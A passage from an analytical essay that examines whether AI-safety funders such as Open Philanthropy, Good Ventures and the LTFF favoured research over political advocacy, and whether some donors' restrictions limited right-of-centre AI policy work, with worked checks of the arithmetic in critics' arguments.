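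But the critics had noticed a real restriction. Jason, a commenter, pointed out that Muehlhauser's post mentioned recommending right-of-centre work to "several funders" without saying that Good Ventures was one of them. Jason did not blame Good Ventures if it was closed to such work, but he thought such an important funder should say so clearly. Knowing this, someone who cared about conservative AI policy might decide to earn money and donate it instead of looking for a job in the field.

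Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had indeed said it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and fell far short of a ban on anything even slightly right of centre. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked which kinds, but nobody answered in the thread.

Muehlhauser could have been right about most individual refusals while the critics were right about the pattern. Suppose Open Philanthropy's staff review 100 right-of-centre proposals and judge 75 too weak to fund. Good Ventures funds ten of the other 25 and refuses 15 for political reasons. Blaming politics for any one refusal would then be wrong 83% of the time (75 of 90). But if no other donor funds those 15, the restriction cuts the number of funded projects by 60%, from 25 to ten. If other donors fund 12 of them, the cut is only 12%, though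 Good Ventures' own list still shows ten grants.

Muehlhauser believed that other donors had filled the gap. He wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work, and that his team had searched for years but found only a few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka doubted this. He thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. He also argued that the restriction discouraged people from founding organisations that worked with the political right. If so, the funder's preferences partly caused the shortage of good proposals.

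Outsiders can't settle this from the grants, but later events support the critics' main point. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a big change, because it was working with more donors by then, but the announcement confirms that the range had been narrower. If more right-of-centre grants appear from 2026 onwards, they may reflect a change in the donor's rules rather than in the staff's priorities.

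### Do funders prefer research because they employ researchers?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, made a more ambitious argument in a 2025 series of posts called *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He believed the field already had plenty of policy ideas and needed people to promote them to politicians. He thought funders kept paying for more research mainly because their own staff came from research.

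He began by counting people who worked on AI governance in the US, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out CAIP's ten staff because most funders had turned CAIP down and he expected the staff to need new jobs soon. Including them as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1 to one. After allowing for some researchers' part-time advocacy, he still found almost three researchers for every advocate.

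Next he looked at the backgrounds of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He found one definite expert in political advocacy, five possible ones and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each possible expert as half and each person with a little experience as 15%, he got the equivalent of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or 3.8 for each advocacy expert.

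That ratio depends heavily on how the five positions in the middle are counted. It falls to 2.2 to one if all five count fully as advocates and rises to 8.6 to one if they all count as researchers. Some of the five were jobs that Longview was still trying to fill, which Green-Lowe included in his count. Researchers outnumber advocates under any of these weightings, so his basic observation about staffing holds.

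His claim about spending has less support. He wrote that the grantmakers had decided to fund about three times as many research grants as advocacy grants, but he had counted people in the field, not grants, and some of those people may have had other funders. If an experienced Washington advocate costs $300,000 a year and a researcher costs $150,000, his counts imply about $30 million for research and $17 million for advocacy, a spending ratio of only 1.8 to one. He also wrote that donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI governance each year and that most of it went to research. Even at $300,000 each, everyone he counted would cost only about $77 million. The rest could have gone to other countries or to fieldbuilding, which he left out. He would have needed grant data to show that most of the money paid for research.

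Several good reasons for preferring research remain plausible, though Green-Lowe thought he had ruled them out. Muehlhauser had given one in his November 2024 post, explaining that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding went to developing talent and basic knowledge because it was very uncertain about how large the risks from AI were, which ones mattered most and what could reduce them. A funder with that strategy would also tend to hire researchers, so the strategy could explain both the staffing and the grants.

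Tax law also puts some advocacy at a disadvantage, because Americans can't deduct donations to 501(c)(4) groups, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to them. There may also be few advocates ready for a grant. CAIP's former staff member counted more than ten programmes that trained AI safety researchers and none that prepared people to go straight into advocacy. He accepted that a funder might reasonably demand more from an advocacy group, because a bad research project usually just wastes money, while clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or help to pass a bad law that is hard to repeal.

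Comparing the funders gives mixed evidence for Green-Lowe's theory. He rated SFF above average for political expertise, and SFF funded CAIP more than once, which fits the theory. But one of SFF's Recommenders told CAIP that they were not a Washington insider and had mostly deferred to people there. Open Philanthropy, whose staff he considered too academic, had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. One LTFF manager had worked at CAIP until February 2024 but still thought political advocacy was unpromising in general. With only five funders, a couple of cases like these could support or contradict the theory by chance.

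Green-Lowe also misread the LTFF's fictional grants. None of the 20 examples he looked at involved direct political advocacy, and he took this as a sign of how little advocacy the LTFF would even consider. But the LTFF had created the examples from applications it picked at random within each band of scores. If 5% of the applications in the pool had been for advocacy, 20 random picks would have included none 36% of the time. Bias among the managers could have kept advocacy applications out of the higher bands, but so could a shortage of good ones.

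Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft of his post on staffing a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he thought none of them answered his main point. One grantmaker warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. In the comments, a defender of Open Philanthropy wrote that its AI teams had only about ten people and often consulted others who knew policy well. Green-Lowe replied that the think tank staff they consulted were mostly researchers too, and that knowing what a good law would look like was different from knowing how to persuade politicians to pass it.

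In another discussion, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff gave a different explanation, saying that the organization was keen to fund communications and advocacy but had taken a while to build up enough staff who understood the opportunities. This partly supports Green-Lowe, since it means a lack of suitable staff had held back advocacy grants, but it doesn't support his suggestion that the existing staff were biased towards people like themselves.

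The letters that CAIP received don't settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups. Longview wrote that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Neither letter included scores or a comparison with the groups that got money. Several people familiar with the funders told CAIP's former staff member that CAIP's difficulties had more to do with its own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, than with a general dislike of advocacy. If they were right, CAIP's rejections are poor evidence of how funders treat advocacy in general.

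Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, and Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If advocacy grants now increase, Green-Lowe may feel vindicated. But a funder that decides to spend more on advocacy will probably first hire people who understand it, so the increase could be due to a new strategy as much as to the new staff.

### When spending does reveal priorities

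Spending is better evidence of a funder's priorities when the pattern is large, lasts for years and fits the funder's stated goals. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Publication lag doesn't affect these totals, because Coefficient Giving reported them itself. Multi-year grants may exaggerate the growth. But even if half of the 2026 money were for later years and all of the 2024 money were for that year, the 2026 total would still be three times the 2024 total.

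Coefficient Giving also explained the growth. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready if new donors enter the field. Coefficient Giving has hired more people and encouraged grantees to propose larger budgets, so an outsider can safely conclude that AI safety has become a bigger priority. The totals are less useful for judging individual projects. Coefficient Giving calls them a "proxy" for how many exciting opportunities it is finding, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

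Some of the innocent explanations for low spending also become evidence of priorities over time. A shortage of staff can explain one year of low spending, but a funder that could have hired specialists but hasn't after five years has probably decided that other work matters more. Donors' restrictions also reflect priorities, even if those priorities are the donor's and not those of the staff who recommend the grants. Someone deciding whether to start a conservative AI policy group in 2024 had more reason to care about what Good Ventures would fund than about what Open Philanthropy's staff would have liked it to fund.

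By this standard, Green-Lowe was right that Open Philanthropy put research ahead of advocacy. The public grants fit that view, and Muehlhauser had said openly that most of its AI money went to talent and basic knowledge rather than to campaigns for particular policies. It is much harder to find out why Open Philanthropy chose that strategy, because a funder with biased researchers on its staff could have made the same grants as one with a sound case for more research.
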